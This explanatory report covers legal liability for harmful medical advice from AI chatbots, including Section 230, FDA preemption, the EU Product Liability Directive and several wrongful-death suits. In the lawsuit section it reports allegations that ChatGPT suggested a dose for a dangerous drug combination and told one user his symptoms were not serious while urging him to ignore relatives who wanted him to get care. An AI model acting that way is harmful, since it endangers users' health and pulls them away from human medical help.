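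The rulings so far concern other uses of AI. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal court in California found that Section 230 protected a website that used generative AI to moderate posts, but the same court has found that the law might not cover using AI to improve advertisements. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter caution that in one of the advertising rulings, *Bouck v. Meta*, the court assumed the allegations were true and made no findings of fact. Courts have become more reluctant to apply the protection at this early stage, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

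Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let a defamation claim over statements by Google's Bard chatbot proceed, relying on ordinary defamation law and leaving the new questions about AI for later. Companies also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The judge in *Garcia* did not accept that argument in her ruling, but left it open.

### What disclaimers and FDA authorisation achieve

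British law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, even if the user accepted terms that say otherwise. US law varies more, but courts are often unwilling to enforce waivers of this liability for medical care. Terms of use may still require private arbitration or serve as evidence of what the maker intended.

A disclaimer can also serve as a warning, though a general one does little to counter specific advice. Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued OpenAI over the death of their 19-year-old son, Sam Nelson, who had combined Xanax, alcohol and the herbal product kratom. ChatGPT told him the combination was unsafe but didn't say that it could kill him, and then suggested a dose, according to EMARKETER's *New OpenAI lawsuit puts ChatGPT Health under scrutiny*. OpenAI replied that he had used a version it has since retired and that ChatGPT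 is no substitute for medical care. If the account of the conversation is right, suggesting a dose made the warning much weaker.

FDA authorisation can block some state-law claims, depending on the route. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval bars claims that would impose requirements different from the FDA's. A 510(k) clearance generally doesn't bar such claims, because it mainly establishes that a device is equivalent to an older one. The law is less settled for De Novo, the most likely route for the clinic's chatbot, and the outcome may depend on how specific the FDA's controls are. A patient can often still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements. A company that relies on enforcement discretion has no authorisation to use as a defence.

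### The new EU Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, so a chatbot released earlier stays under the old rules unless its maker later modifies it substantially. Replacing the foundation model could well count as a substantial modification.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. It expressly covers software and AI, and its definition of damage includes psychological harm, as Inside Privacy explained. It applies whether software runs on a phone or in the cloud, so calling a chatbot a service wouldn't take it outside the rules. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and that might include the developer of the foundation model. A clinic that only uses the chatbot to provide care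 generally falls outside the directive, but the patient can still sue the clinic under national law.

The directive may still leave room to dispute liability for a chatbot's words, because its recitals say that information isn't a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a reader was injured after following a newspaper tip that mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker may cite that case, but the comparison isn't very convincing, because assessing symptoms is the purpose of the clinic's chatbot but not of a newspaper.

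The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a court can require the company to present it in an understandable form, so handing over thousands of raw logs may not be enough.
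- The court presumes a defect if the company doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Where the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely.

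The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one may matter most for the man with chest tightness, because he can't explain why a language model gave his symptoms too little weight. He would still have to show that a defect was likely, perhaps with evidence that the model failed the company's own tests.

Most national laws implementing the directive may be late. By around August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, according to Reed Smith. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company and may have to sue under the old law.

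The national versions will also differ. The directive generally lets a maker avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but Finland will keep its exclusion of that defence. The defence wouldn't help makers much when a chatbot misses an emergency, since that risk is well known. Draft laws in Finland and Sweden use wording that may make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain.

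CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland has to adopt the directive too. Great Britain keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which applies to "goods" and may not cover software that a patient uses through a website. The man would probably have to sue for negligence there.

### The lawsuits so far

| Case | Alleged harm | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived in May 2025, before a reported settlement in January 2026 |
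| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Filed in August 2025, with OpenAI blaming misuse |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a man who had killed his mother | A federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause it for a related state case |
| *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* | Fatal overdose after advice on combining drugs | Filed in May 2026 |
| *Winters v. OpenAI* | Near-fatal blood clot in the lung | Filed in July 2026 and joined to the coordinated California cases |
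| Epilepsy case against OpenAI | Death after a plan to stop medicine | Filed in 2026 |

As of early December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether a chatbot's maker is liable for harmful health advice. In *Garcia*, the court decided only that the claims could continue, and the case settled before a jury heard them. The ruling in *Lyons* was about procedure (Daily Journal, 2026).

Of the claimants' stories, that of Winters, a pastor, most resembles a missed emergency. He alleges that from June 2024 ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and repeatedly assured him that his dizziness and groin tenderness weren't serious. In July 2025 a large clot blocked blood flow in his lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors attributed it to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice. If they testify to this, he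 will have unusually direct evidence of causation.

The chatbot at first told him to see a physician, but the suit alleges that it later dropped this advice and encouraged him to ignore friends and relatives who urged him to get care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. OpenAI could argue that he had a year in which to see a doctor, and Winters could reply that he didn't because the chatbot reassured him. He also cites California's recent rules on AI and health care licences. If he means AB 489, that law took effect almost six months after his injury, so older licensing law may be a better basis for his claim.

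Other families make similar claims. Nelson's parents allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unlicensed practice of medicine, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reported that they also want the court to pause ChatGPT Health, which didn't exist when Nelson died. The parents in the epilepsy case described earlier also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

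Most of the earlier cases concern self-harm, but their rulings on duty of care, product liability and Section 230 would also affect claims over medical advice. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI argued in the Raine case that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death. That defence would be harder to use against someone who asked an ordinary question about a symptom.

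On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California brought suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco into one coordinated proceeding (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In July, the claimants' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Four more private suits followed in October, in the same week that eight state attorneys general filed their own (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The families were still arguing their cases on 1 December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026).

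### Whether developers or providers should answer for the harm

Vaidya reported that US provider groups urged the FDA in October 2026 to hold makers responsible for their devices, arguing that makers are best placed to evaluate them. The FDA can set safety duties but can't decide who compensates an injured patient. The same reasoning still applies to liability, because a small practice can't inspect a model's training data or run 300 emergency vignettes after every update. Making the practice pay for a hidden fault would therefore do little to prevent the next one.

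Developers can reply that the clinic controls the setting, because it decides which patients may use the chatbot, whether a nurse answers the phone and how soon anyone reads an alert. Britain's National Commission, which also favoured shared responsibility, wanted health bodies to make sure patients have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard, according to HTN.

Another reply is that strict liability would discourage useful tools. In the earlier example, patients deciding alone would miss 160 emergencies a month and the chatbot would miss 100. If one in ten missed emergencies led to serious injury, the chatbot would reduce serious injuries from 16 a month to ten. If the company had to pay $1 million for each of those ten, it would owe $10 million a month, or $100 per conversation, with no reduction for the six injuries it prevented. It might then withdraw a product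 that makes patients safer overall.

Product liability law still requires a defect, so that objection is weaker here than it would be against a rule that made companies pay for every bad outcome. If the company could reasonably have added red-flag rules that would catch half the missed emergencies, it might have to pay for about five injuries a month, and it could avoid most of that cost by adding the rules. This liability encourages the company to make the product safer without making it insure every patient who uses it.

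The fairest way to divide liability is by who controlled the part that failed. The software company should pay when a patient clearly describes an emergency and the chatbot misses it, and the clinic should pay when its staff ignore an alert or close the nurse line that the safety case depends on. The foundation model's developer should share the cost if it hid a known fault or altered a version it had promised to keep unchanged. Their contracts can set these shares in advance and require enough insurance to cover a serious injury, so that the patient doesn't have to work out which company's software made the mistake before anyone pays.
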